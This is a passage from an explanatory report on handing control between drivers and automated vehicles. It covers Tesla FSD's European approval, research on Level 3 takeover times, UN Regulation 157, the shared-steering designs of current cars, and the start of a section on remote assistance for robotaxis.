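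FSD does not meet all of the rule's requirements, so Tesla applied under Article 39, an EU procedure for new technology that does not fit existing rules. Among other things, Tesla asked to omit prompts to hold the wheel when a camera can monitor the driver, and to let the car exceed the detected speed limit in some traffic.

Tesla argues that regulators should judge the driver and the software together, because a supervised system doesn't have to be flawless. The argument is reasonable, and Tesla's figures measure the two together. In North America in 2025, Teslas using FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, depending on the type of road. Tesla also reports a third as many fatigue events on motorways. It says inattention warnings came shortly before only 2.5 percent of lane changes, though the absence of a warning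 shows only that the monitor detected no inattention.

A larger weakness, which Tesla acknowledges, is that the collision comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose FSD and manual driving are equally safe, with one collision per million easy miles and five per million hard ones. If 90 percent of FSD miles are easy but only 60 percent of manual miles are, FSD will have 1.4 collisions per million miles and manual driving 2.6. FSD will then appear 46 percent safer without preventing any collisions. Drivers who take over before difficult junctions would produce this pattern. The real difference may still be partly due to FSD, but the comparison can't show how much.

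RDW tested the system for more than 18 months and approved it for Dutch roads in April 2026. At first it called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems because FSD monitors the driver strictly. After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* used the more cautious phrase "at least as safe". It added that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. At the American death rate used by Kalra and Paddock, only about 0.16 deaths would be expected over that distance, so the absence of deaths would be weak evidence of safety. The absence of any injuries would be much stronger evidence, since about 11 would be expected.

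RDW also warns that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. This makes both the American crashes and Tesla's favourable American collision figures weaker evidence about the European system.

Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, and member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

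One of Tesla's requests is that the car be allowed to start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, regardless of what the monitor has detected about the driver, even during a warning. This can be sensible when a lane is ending and staying in it would be more dangerous. In other cases, the car would begin a manoeuvre that needs supervision while its own camera indicates that nobody is supervising.

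## Takeover by a driver who was allowed to look away

At Level 3, it is normal for nobody to be watching the road until the car issues a takeover request.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers consider the driver to have taken over once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10 percent of its travel. The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the driver must be in control, such as the first cone of a closed lane. Takeover quality describes how well the person then drives, measured for example by the hardest braking or the smallest time to collision.

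If a driver has 7 seconds to respond to a takeover request and brakes after 2, 5 seconds remain. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calls this remaining time the takeover buffer.

The time a driver has to take over depends on why the takeover is needed. In a planned takeover, such as at a motorway exit shown on the car's map, the car can request it a minute ahead. In an urgent one, the car may detect an obstacle, such as traffic cones, only seconds before reaching it. In a silent failure, the car makes no request, so researchers have to measure something else, such as how many seconds remained before the collision when the driver acted.

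### From the alert to stable control

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h while the driver reads on a phone, and it requests a takeover 7 seconds before it reaches the cones. The times below are invented but realistic, and the distances assume a constant speed.

| Seconds after the request | What the driver does | Distance to the cones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hears the alert | 194 m |
| 0.7 | Looks up from the phone | 175 m |
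| 1.5 | Has put the phone down and holds the wheel | 153 m |
| 1.5 to 3 | Sees the cones, checks the mirror, notices the van and decides to merge behind it | 153 to 111 m |
| 3 | Begins to steer | 111 m |
| 6 | Is in the next lane | 28 m |
| 9 | Holds a steady speed and position | Past the first cone |

The takeover time is 3 seconds, although the driver's hands were on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. A sensor in the wheel would register the same grip whether or not the driver had seen the van. Two of the studies in Liang and colleagues' review found that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different situations, perhaps because this is largely a reflex. Working out what to do takes longer when the scene is complicated. A driver can also look at the road without understanding what is happening. On a test track, some drivers looked straight at an object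 and still hit it.

If the car switched off its automation as soon as it detected the driver's hands on the wheel, it would hand control to someone who did not yet know about the van. Some drivers with little time to react also begin by wrenching the wheel or braking so hard that they endanger the traffic behind them.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

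To isolate the effect of each factor, the researchers compared conditions within the same study. A plus sign means that drivers took longer.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
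| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Some request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

A driver holding a device can take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to notice and process the alert, so Zhang and colleagues advise against handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. Watching a film on a mounted screen would be safer. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and start to act before they have to.

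Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to resume control, mainly because they have time to check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average. A short takeover time may therefore mean only that the situation was dangerous, and a carmaker that tried to minimise takeover time could end up requesting takeovers too late.

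Practice probably makes the pooled figures too optimistic for car owners. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, whereas an owner might get a first urgent request after months of uneventful trips. Some studies also left out people who never reacted, which lowers the average takeover time.

Only five of the studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues contrast the pooled average with 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which they calculate took 1.14 seconds on average. This is much shorter, but the manufacturers' test drivers were trained and were supposed to be watching, so comparing them with people who were reading is a poor test of simulators. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and realistic simulators, though they suspect that people react less urgently when they know they cannot get hurt. The direction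 of an effect, such as that of a handheld phone, is likely to carry over to the road better than its exact size.

### Why the average is a bad target

Takeover times have a long tail. Nobody responds in less than no time, but some people need several times as long as others. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this shape. If the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5, the share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is

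1 − Φ((ln t − ln 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The average is then 2.8 seconds.

| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted by then |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the average) | 40% |
| 5 s | 8% |
| 7 s | 2% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

If a system allowed drivers only the average takeover time, two in five would take over too late. Even with 10 seconds allowed, a fleet that issued a million takeover requests a year would have about 2,800 late takeovers.

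The table also understates the risk, because drivers must act early enough to finish avoiding the cones before they reach them. If changing lanes takes 3 seconds after the first input, a 7-second time budget is enough only for drivers who act within 4 seconds, and 17 percent would not.

These figures are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fits the averages from different experiments, which does not show that individual drivers' times follow one. Takeover times can vary much more when nothing is urgent. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all, and a curve fitted to data from alert volunteers cannot be used to predict how often that happens. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget.

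### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues' review lists 11 studies that recommend budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. These studies are good evidence that very short budgets are dangerous. But eight of them recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one, so they could not have found the point at which more time stops helping.

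A longer time budget probably stops helping at some point, because drivers who get a takeover request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and go back to their film. The review therefore proposes a qualitative curve, still to be measured, on which outcomes first improve with a longer budget and then slowly get worse. The right budget is likely to differ between people. In one of the studies, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

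An adaptive budget would be longer when the driver is likely to need more time:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, looked for the best time buffer for a takeover. They had 57 people drive on a simulated motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Each person took over nine times, always with 7 seconds' warning before reaching a crash ahead. Nobody collided with it, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and felt less safe. Performance was best when 5 to 6 seconds were left after the driver's first input. Drivers also said how much time they would have liked, and the researchers used their answers to derive a rule in which the car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it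 is longer.

The experiment cannot show that a longer buffer caused the better driving. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who reacted within 2 seconds had 5 or 6 left. They may have been better drivers, or have faced easier traffic. Testing this would require giving slow drivers more time and checking whether they then drive as well as the fast ones.

The rule also has an odd jump. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1, gets only 8.4. The rule's average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds, but its buffers came from those same drivers' answers, and none of the drivers tried an adaptive budget.

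The time available for a takeover is limited by how far away the car can detect the hazard, whatever rule sets the budget. At 100 km/h, a budget of 9.35 seconds means requesting a takeover 260 metres before the cones. If the car first detects them at 150 metres, the driver has at most 5.4 seconds, however slow the driver is predicted to be. Adaptive budgets are therefore best suited to planned takeovers and hazards that the car can detect from far away.

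### Predicting whether a driver is ready

An adaptive budget requires predicting the takeover time before the request goes out. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a model on 519 of the average times that Zhang and colleagues had collected, using 18 variables such as urgency, the type of alert and what the driver was doing. Because each of those times is a group average, the model can learn from them how quickly a group will respond on average, but not whether a particular driver has just fallen asleep.

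The car needs sensors in the cabin to check whether the driver is ready to take over. A camera can detect where the driver is looking, and sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect whether the driver is in position. Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity might reveal drowsiness or mental load in someone who looks alert. Liang and colleagues rate the evidence for position as the strongest, though position is the least informative signal of whether the driver understands the situation. They treat physiological signals as an optional extra because movement and poor contact easily disturb them.

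Some recent results suggest that monitoring the driver is not enough. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a simulator with two hazards, a pedestrian and a crash that blocked the road. Before the takeover, participants either had no extra task, held a conversation or did a memory exercise. The study recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and blood flow in the front of the brain. The type of hazard affected the takeover most, with pedestrians leading to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crash. The extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car.

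A good prediction therefore needs a description of the hazard as well as the driver. Describing the hazard can be difficult because a car often issues a takeover request when it cannot interpret the scene.

Brain signals are far from practical use. In Wang and colleagues' simulator experiment with silent failures, drivers who reported better awareness of the situation tended to show patterns of brain activity associated with attention. But the statistical models explained at most 11 percent of the variation in any of the brain measures, too little to judge whether a particular driver is ready. The drivers also wore 32 electrodes, which few car owners would accept.

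### Alerts and explanations

The evidence is fairly clear that a message on a screen is a poor takeover request on its own, because a driver who is reading may not see it. Sound and vibration reach drivers wherever they are looking.

Other channels are harder to time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, combined a beep with the smell of peppermint. Drivers reported noticing the smell in 8 of 13 trials when an experimenter was told to release it at the same time as the beep, and in 2 of 8 when the instruction came three seconds before the beep. The equipment did not measure when the scent reached the drivers, and technical problems reduced 54 planned trials to 33, so the researchers draw no conclusion about the best timing. An earlier, gentler signal could still be useful in another form, such as a chime before the takeover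 request that prompts the driver to put the phone away.

An alert can also include the reason for the takeover. Hearing "Take over, right lane closed" might save the driver some searching, but it also takes time. Zhang and colleagues report that alerts indicating where the hazard was did not make people respond faster on average, though they note that such alerts might still improve what people do next.

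In *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) told drivers the reason for a takeover request after the takeover. The drivers felt they understood the system better, but they did not trust it more. Such an explanation might still help drivers recognise similar situations later. This is worth testing, because people respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate a request.

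### When the car does not ask

None of these alerts helps if the car has not detected the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with silent failures, the surroundings affected takeovers much more than the type of display did.

Drivers who took over often did so late, and on average they had 1.1 seconds to spare. They had about a second more when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. At night they had 0.6 seconds less than by day, and their odds of taking over were about a fifteenth as high, after allowing for other factors.

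Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers trust the car less in the dark and pay more attention, but their measurements support only part of this. Drivers did trust the car less at night, and their muscles were more often tensed for action. But they took over less often than by day and rated their awareness of the situation lower, although Wang and colleagues state the opposite about awareness in their discussion.

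Boxes around detected objects improved awareness more than boxes combined with the planned path, which suggests that the extra line cluttered the view.

Conditions on the road would usually be harder. The participants had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six in one drive, so they had good reason to expect another. The simulator paused as soon as they braked or steered, so the experiment did not test whether they would have avoided the hazard. Most importantly, it simulated a Level 2 car, whose driver is supposed to be watching. The display was projected onto the view of the road, where a Level 3 driver looking down at a book would not see it. In an earlier experiment by Louw and colleagues, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to a silent lane-keeping failure and left their lane more often.

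Level 3 therefore depends on silent failures being very rare. A carmaker cannot count on the driver to catch them.

### What the car must do if nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 driving on motorways in Europe, Japan and other countries that apply it. When it came into force in January 2021, it allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. In January 2023, an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes.

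The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event or a fault, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. What follows has a fixed order:

| Time after the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| From the start | Keep driving safely, slowing down if necessary |
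| By 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger |
| From 10 seconds | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

In that manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally in its lane and at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre without waiting for the 10 seconds.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It would therefore have to issue the takeover demand at least 524 metres before the motorway ends, which is easy with a map. But if a row of cones appears 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h, the car needs 96 metres to stop at the same rate, so it must start braking within about two seconds. Most drivers would still be looking around at that point, so in urgent cases the safety of a Level 3 car depends largely on its ability to brake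 by itself.

If the driver responds to a takeover demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking the direction of the eyes or head. A driver can still override the system by steering firmly. Some systems instead share the steering with the driver for a few seconds and hand it over gradually.

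Until it issues a transition demand, the car must keep checking that the driver could respond to one. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it must issue the demand. The driver may therefore read but not sleep. The checks require only that the driver be able to respond, which is a much lower standard than knowing what is happening on the road.

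### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Carmakers seem to have had more trouble selling Level 3 than getting it approved.

| System | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | Withdrawn; missing from the new S-Class and the revised EQS |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Withdrawn from the 7 Series; development continues |
| Stellantis STLA AutoDrive | Declared ready in February 2025, then shelved without going on sale |
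| Arcfox Alpha S | Approved in China in December 2025; in a pilot on designated routes |
| BYD, Changan and Volkswagen systems | In development or testing in China; Changan and Volkswagen plan customer cars for 2027 |
| General Motors' eyes-off system | Planned for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ |

Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that Drive Pilot had been of limited practical use and that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the article, the system worked only in congested motorway traffic at up to 64 km/h, by day, in good weather and on roads that Mercedes had mapped in detail. American customers paid $2,500 a year for it. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in mass production until after 2030.

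BMW gives weak demand as its reason but has not given up on the technology, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis hesitated over cost and technical difficulty as well as demand, as 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports. The same article explains that Level 3 costs much more than Level 2 because, once the driver may look away, the manufacturer has to prove that the car can handle many more rare situations and takes on more of the legal risk.

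None of these companies blames the takeover, but it probably contributes to the narrow conditions that put buyers off. If a car detects a hazard 200 metres away, its driver has 11 seconds before reaching it at 64 km/h, but only 6 seconds at 120 km/h, the top speed in BYD's Chinese tests.

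## Shared control, with driver and automation acting together

In shared control, the driver and the automation act on the same steering or pedals at the same time. The driver is therefore already involved when something goes wrong, whereas in a takeover the whole driving task passes to the driver at once.

Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, contrast shared control with traded control, in which the driver and the system take turns. A Level 3 takeover is traded control, as is a Level 2 system that stops centring the car in its lane as soon as the driver turns the wheel. Automatic emergency braking isn't shared control either, because it acts briefly and by itself. If the driver turns the wheel slightly while a system is on and the car's path then depends on both of them, they are sharing control.

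Sharing the steering doesn't raise the level of automation. In today's cars it is a Level 2 feature.

### The case for sharing

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue that the persistent problems of automation arise because people don't understand it or its designers didn't understand people. They want drivers to stay in control, continuously feel what the system is doing, keep interacting with it, and get better performance or less effort. They say forces on the steering wheel can meet all four goals. If the wheel begins to turn for a merge, a driver holding it feels the manoeuvre begin and can stop it by keeping the wheel still.

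Flemisch and colleagues applied a horse-riding metaphor to cars. On loose reins, the horse chooses the way and the rider feels what it is doing, while on tight reins the rider decides. Abbink and colleagues describe a flight simulator with both modes, where a pilot on loose reins can switch to tight reins by continuing to push firmly against the system. The comparison is limited because a horse will usually refuse to walk into a ditch, but a system that has missed a row of cones will pull steadily towards them.

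### Guidance that the driver can feel

In haptic guidance, a motor adds a torque to the steering wheel in the driver's hands:

guidance torque = K × (θ* − θ)

θ is the current angle of the wheel, θ* is the angle the system has calculated as best, and K is the stiffness. The effect is like a spring between the wheel and θ*. A very high K amounts to full automation and a K of zero to manual driving. The wheel's position still steers the car, so the driver feels every disagreement.

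Suppose a driver wants to turn the wheel 8 degrees further left than θ* to keep clear of a lorry. On top of the wheel's normal resistance, this takes 2 newton metres (N·m) of torque if the stiffness is 0.25 N·m per degree, and 8 N·m if it is 1 N·m per degree. At the rim of an ordinary wheel, 2 N·m is roughly the force needed to lift 1 kilogram, and 8 N·m the force needed to lift 4 kilograms.

A stiffer steering wheel gives the driver more help but is harder to overpower. Abbink and colleagues found that designers had mostly chosen the stiffness by trial and error. Two Japanese simulator studies, *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) and *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), capped the torque at 5 N·m so that drivers could always override it.

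Guidance also works through the accelerator. Abbink and his colleagues in Delft built a pedal that became stiffer as the car got closer to the one in front. The extra stiffness can discourage a driver from accelerating, but it cannot drive the car.

A tug on the wheel shows the driver which way the system is steering, but not why. The system may be avoiding a pedestrian or just returning to the middle of the lane.

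### Blending two commands

Blended control combines the commands after the driver has given theirs:

u = a·u(human) + (1 − a)·u(machine)

u is the steering angle that reaches the road wheels, and a is the driver's weight, between 0 and 1. The car needs electronics that can turn the road wheels by a different amount from the one the driver asked for. IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016) presents blending and haptic guidance as separate designs.

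In the table, the driver wants 10 degrees and the machine wants to go straight on.

| Driver's weight a | Result if the driver asks for 10° | What the driver must ask for to get 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 10° |
| 0.8 | 8° | 12.5° |
| 0.5 | 5° | 20° |
| 0.2 | 2° | 50° |

If the weight changes during a drive, the same hand movement has a different effect, and the driver may feel nothing at the wheel to explain it. Abbink and colleagues object that this makes it hard for people to know when and how to disagree with the machine. They also expect it to weaken the driver's sense of how the vehicle responds, which matters if the automation fails. One advantage of blending is that it can correct a bad steering movement without the driver and the automation pushing against each other.

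### Who gets how much authority

Both designs need a rule for dividing authority, either through the stiffness K or through the weight a. A fixed value is simplest, and drivers can get used to it.

The system's authority can also depend on risk. A lane-keeping system from Delft estimated how far the car would be from its intended path in 0.7 seconds, and stiffened the wheel as the car neared the edge of the lane. Drivers stayed in their lane better and steered less, but they sometimes resisted the guidance because they preferred a different path through the bend. Greater danger justifies giving the system more authority only if the system is more likely than the driver to be right, and a system that has missed an obstacle will also underestimate the risk.

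Other designs adjust authority to the driver's state. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) describes an experiment that used the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. This signal can be ambiguous, since drivers may tense their arms because they are determined to take control or because they are frightened.

Like a path planner, predictive control chooses commands by comparing the costs of many options over the next few seconds. Game-theoretic control gives the driver and the machine separate costs because their goals may differ. It then searches for an equilibrium, a pair of commands in which neither side could lower its own cost by changing its command alone. The result depends on how accurately the machine estimates the driver's goals.

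### When driver and system swerve in opposite directions

Suppose a box 1 metre wide lies in the road, with room on both sides. The driver steers to pass 2 metres to the left of its centre, and the system steers to pass 2 metres to the right. Both paths are safe. With left as negative and equal weights, the blended path is

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (+2) = 0

and the car hits the box in the middle.

Giving the driver somewhat more weight doesn't prevent the collision. If the car is 2 metres wide, its centre must pass at least 1.5 metres from the centre of the box to miss it. The blended path passes at 2 − 4a metres, so the car misses the box only if a is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125, and a driver with 80 percent of the weight would still hit it.

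A game-theoretic controller can fail in the same way. Let x be the car's sideways position, the sum of the driver's contribution d and the machine's contribution m. Suppose each side's cost is its squared distance from its preferred path plus its squared effort:

driver's cost = (x + 2)² + d²

machine's cost = (x − 2)² + m²

The equilibrium is d = −2 and m = 2, so x is again 0. The driver and the machine push hard in opposite directions, and the car goes straight on. Adding the obstacle to the costs can create two good solutions, one where both go left and one where both go right, but the machine still has to infer which one the driver intends.

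With haptic guidance, the driver would feel the motor's resistance and could overpower the motor if its torque were capped. But if the driver takes half a second to notice the resistance and push harder, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres.

In an experiment with a milder version of this conflict, Griffiths and Gillespie (2005) placed objects in the middle of the lane, and drivers had to steer around them while the guidance kept pulling toward the centre. According to Abbink and colleagues, drivers worked harder and hit more of the objects with guidance than without it.

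Arbitration, the process of settling such conflicts, therefore has to choose between paths before it combines any commands:

1. Work out a path on each side of the obstacle and discard any that would cause a collision.
2. Estimate from the driver's steering, and perhaps gaze, which side the driver is choosing.
3. If that side is clear, make it the system's target too.
4. Keep to that choice unless it becomes unsafe, so that the car doesn't swing between the two.

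After that, blending is much safer, because both commands lead to the same side. If the driver hasn't chosen a side, or has chosen a blocked one, the system needs another response, such as braking.

Della Penna and colleagues (2010) tested a haptic version in a driving simulator. When an object appeared ahead, the system softened the wheel around the steering angle that led straight into the object. In very urgent cases the stiffness could become negative, so the wheel pushed away from that angle and drivers had to make an effort to keep going straight. Once they chose a side, the guidance helped them along that path. With this support, drivers crashed less, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, a time in which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 3 metres.

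Abbink and colleagues want to let the driver choose which side to steer towards, because the driver may understand the situation better. They add that carmakers may not want responsibility for a choice such as hitting a pedestrian or steering into a ditch. Leaving the choice to the driver is reasonable when both sides are open, but much less so when the driver hasn't noticed a car coming up from behind in the next lane.

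### What the experiments have measured

Guidance usually helps in routine driving. Griffiths and Gillespie found that it improved lane following by at least 30 percent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 percent. A driver could use that spare attention for safety, such as checking the mirrors, or for a distraction, such as a phone.

In the experiment with forearm muscles, 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator, both attentive and distracted. Adaptive guidance lowered their workload and the risk of leaving the lane compared with manual driving and with guidance of fixed strength. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel, which works well as long as the guidance is right. They also completed the manoeuvre sooner.

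In an abstract steering task, Abbink and Mulder found that greater stiffness generally improved performance and reduced effort, but increased workload when the person and the automation disagreed.

Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that studies usually compare guidance with manual driving, whereas a carmaker may be choosing between shared steering and automation that steers alone. Abbink and colleagues expect drivers to catch errors more easily when they can feel the automation's actions, but nobody had shown this by 2011. Researchers had also hardly studied overreliance or the loss of driving skill.

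De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, argue that the crucial test of safety is what happens when driver and system conflict, or when the guidance is unreliable or suddenly switches off, rather than how they perform in routine driving. Suppose a bend takes 3 N·m of steering torque, of which the motor supplies 2 and the driver 1. If the motor cuts out, the driver has to push three times as hard, and the wheel begins to straighten until they do. A driver who has loosened their grip will probably take longer to respond.

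### Handing over gradually

A gradual handover avoids that jump by fading out the system's authority. If the motor's torque in the bend fades out over 4 seconds, the driver has to add only 0.5 N·m each second. A gradual handover suits a planned takeover, such as one before a motorway exit.

A slow fade from automated to driver control could be dangerous in an emergency. One second into a 4-second fade, only a quarter of the driver's steering command reaches the road wheels. This would weaken a panicked jerk of the wheel, but also a well-judged swerve around cones. Ideally, the system would fade out quickly for a driver who is steering well and slowly for one who is about to cause a crash, but this requires predicting what the driver will do next.

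*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for making that prediction, a simulated driver with three human limitations: it misjudges distances, reacts strongly to anything that approaches quickly, and acts after a delay. The software uses the last half-second of a real driver's behaviour to estimate how strong each limitation currently is, then simulates the next three seconds to check for a collision.

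Sun and colleagues tested the model with 41 people aged 20 to 35, who each took over 32 times in a simulator (1,312 takeovers). The drivers were travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks in their lane and had 4 to 10 seconds' warning. Before the request, they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. About 350 of the takeovers ended in a collision, judging from the share that the researchers sampled. They ran the model on 200 of these collisions and compared it with two simpler methods. The table shows the share of collisions each method predicted in time.

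| Warning before the collision | Adaptive model | Simulated driver without the limitations | Assuming constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| At least 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| At least 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model was clearly the best at anticipating these collisions. But the test included only takeovers that ended in a collision, so software that predicted one every time would score 100 percent, and the test doesn't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm.

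One of the collisions shows why a system can't simply help drivers go where they steer. The driver braked about 190 metres before the roadworks, then changed lanes and collided with a vehicle coming from behind. The model predicted this 2.6 seconds in advance. A shared controller might have used that time to resist the lane change or help the driver out of it, but the experiment did not test either. Despite the study's title, these drivers did not share control with the car, because pressing the brake switched the automation off at once.

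### Cars that let the driver join in

Carmakers usually call shared steering "cooperative steering". *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compared four Level 2 systems then on American roads. The table adds BMW's iX3, as described in BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*.

| System | When the driver steers within the lane | When the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
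| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | Switches off |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | Switches off |
| GM Super Cruise | Lane centring stops; it can resume once the driver has re-centred the car | Switches off |
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring stops until the driver reactivates it | Switches off |
| BMW iX3 | Stays on during light steering | Stays on during light braking |

According to BMW Group's *Symbiotic Drive*, the iX3 infers what the driver intends from their steering and gaze, adapts to it and then resumes its assistance. BMW says it is the first car in the world whose assistance stays on in this way during braking. This is a form of arbitration between driver and automation, but BMW does not say how often the car infers the driver's intention wrongly.

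Mercedes also allows cooperative steering in MB.Drive Assist Pro, and pressing the accelerator doesn't automatically switch the system off, according to Driving Vision News' *Mercedes urban point to point driving in Sindelfingen* (2026). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System* reports the company's claim that taking control requires only normal steering effort. Selected Californian owners get early access in December 2026, and the rest of the United States follows in spring 2027.

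In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven describes a 45-minute demonstration in San Francisco. When the car was driving close to the oncoming lane, he nudged the wheel, and the car moved over and stayed there. He had to steer through a construction zone himself.

Independent tests mostly check whether a car allows shared steering rather than whether shared steering prevents crashes. In the test from IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the driver gently steers to within 30 centimetres of the lane line and stays there for at least 5 seconds. IIHS wants lane centring to stay on throughout, because drivers may be discouraged from steering if it switches off. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, found that the Mercedes EQE balances the driver's steering with lane guidance. BMW Group cites the iX3's five-star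 Euro NCAP rating as confirmation of its approach, although that rating covers the whole car.

The best evidence about drivers is Mueller and colleagues' survey of 1,260 owners of the four American-market systems. They watched videos of their own make of car overtaking a pickup with a trailer and said what they would do. In the most alarming video, the pickup had been weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which stay on when the driver steers, were 29 percent more likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would steer to one side of their lane (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 46 percent). They were also 48 percent less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel (22 to 67 percent).

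The second difference is small in absolute terms. About 5 percent of Ford and Nissan owners said they would have kept their hands off the wheel, compared with about 10 percent of Tesla and GM owners. When nothing was happening on the road, there was no clear difference between the groups.

In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), one researcher suggests that drivers are reluctant to intervene if they then have to switch the system back on. Other differences between the cars or their owners could also explain the results. Most people in every group believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so few were knowingly avoiding a shutdown. Only 13 to 18 percent, depending on the make, said they preferred to be involved in the steering.

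A system that stays on also has a risk, because a driver may think it has switched off and be surprised when the wheel moves. Switching off is supposed to avoid this confusion, but the survey gives that argument little support, since most Tesla and GM owners were already wrong about what their cars do. However, the survey recorded only what people said they would do. A stronger test would follow owners of both kinds of car on real roads and measure how soon they steer when lane centring makes a mistake.

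## Remote assistance for cars with no driver

A robotaxi has no driver who could share the steering or take over. When its software cannot interpret a scene, the car can stay where it is or send a request for help to a person in an office, who may be on another continent.

### Advice, driving and monitoring

Remote staff can advise a car, drive it, or keep an eye on a whole fleet.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the car does | Who steers and brakes |
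|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The car, using a person's answer or suggestion | The car |
| Remote driving | The remote person | The remote person |
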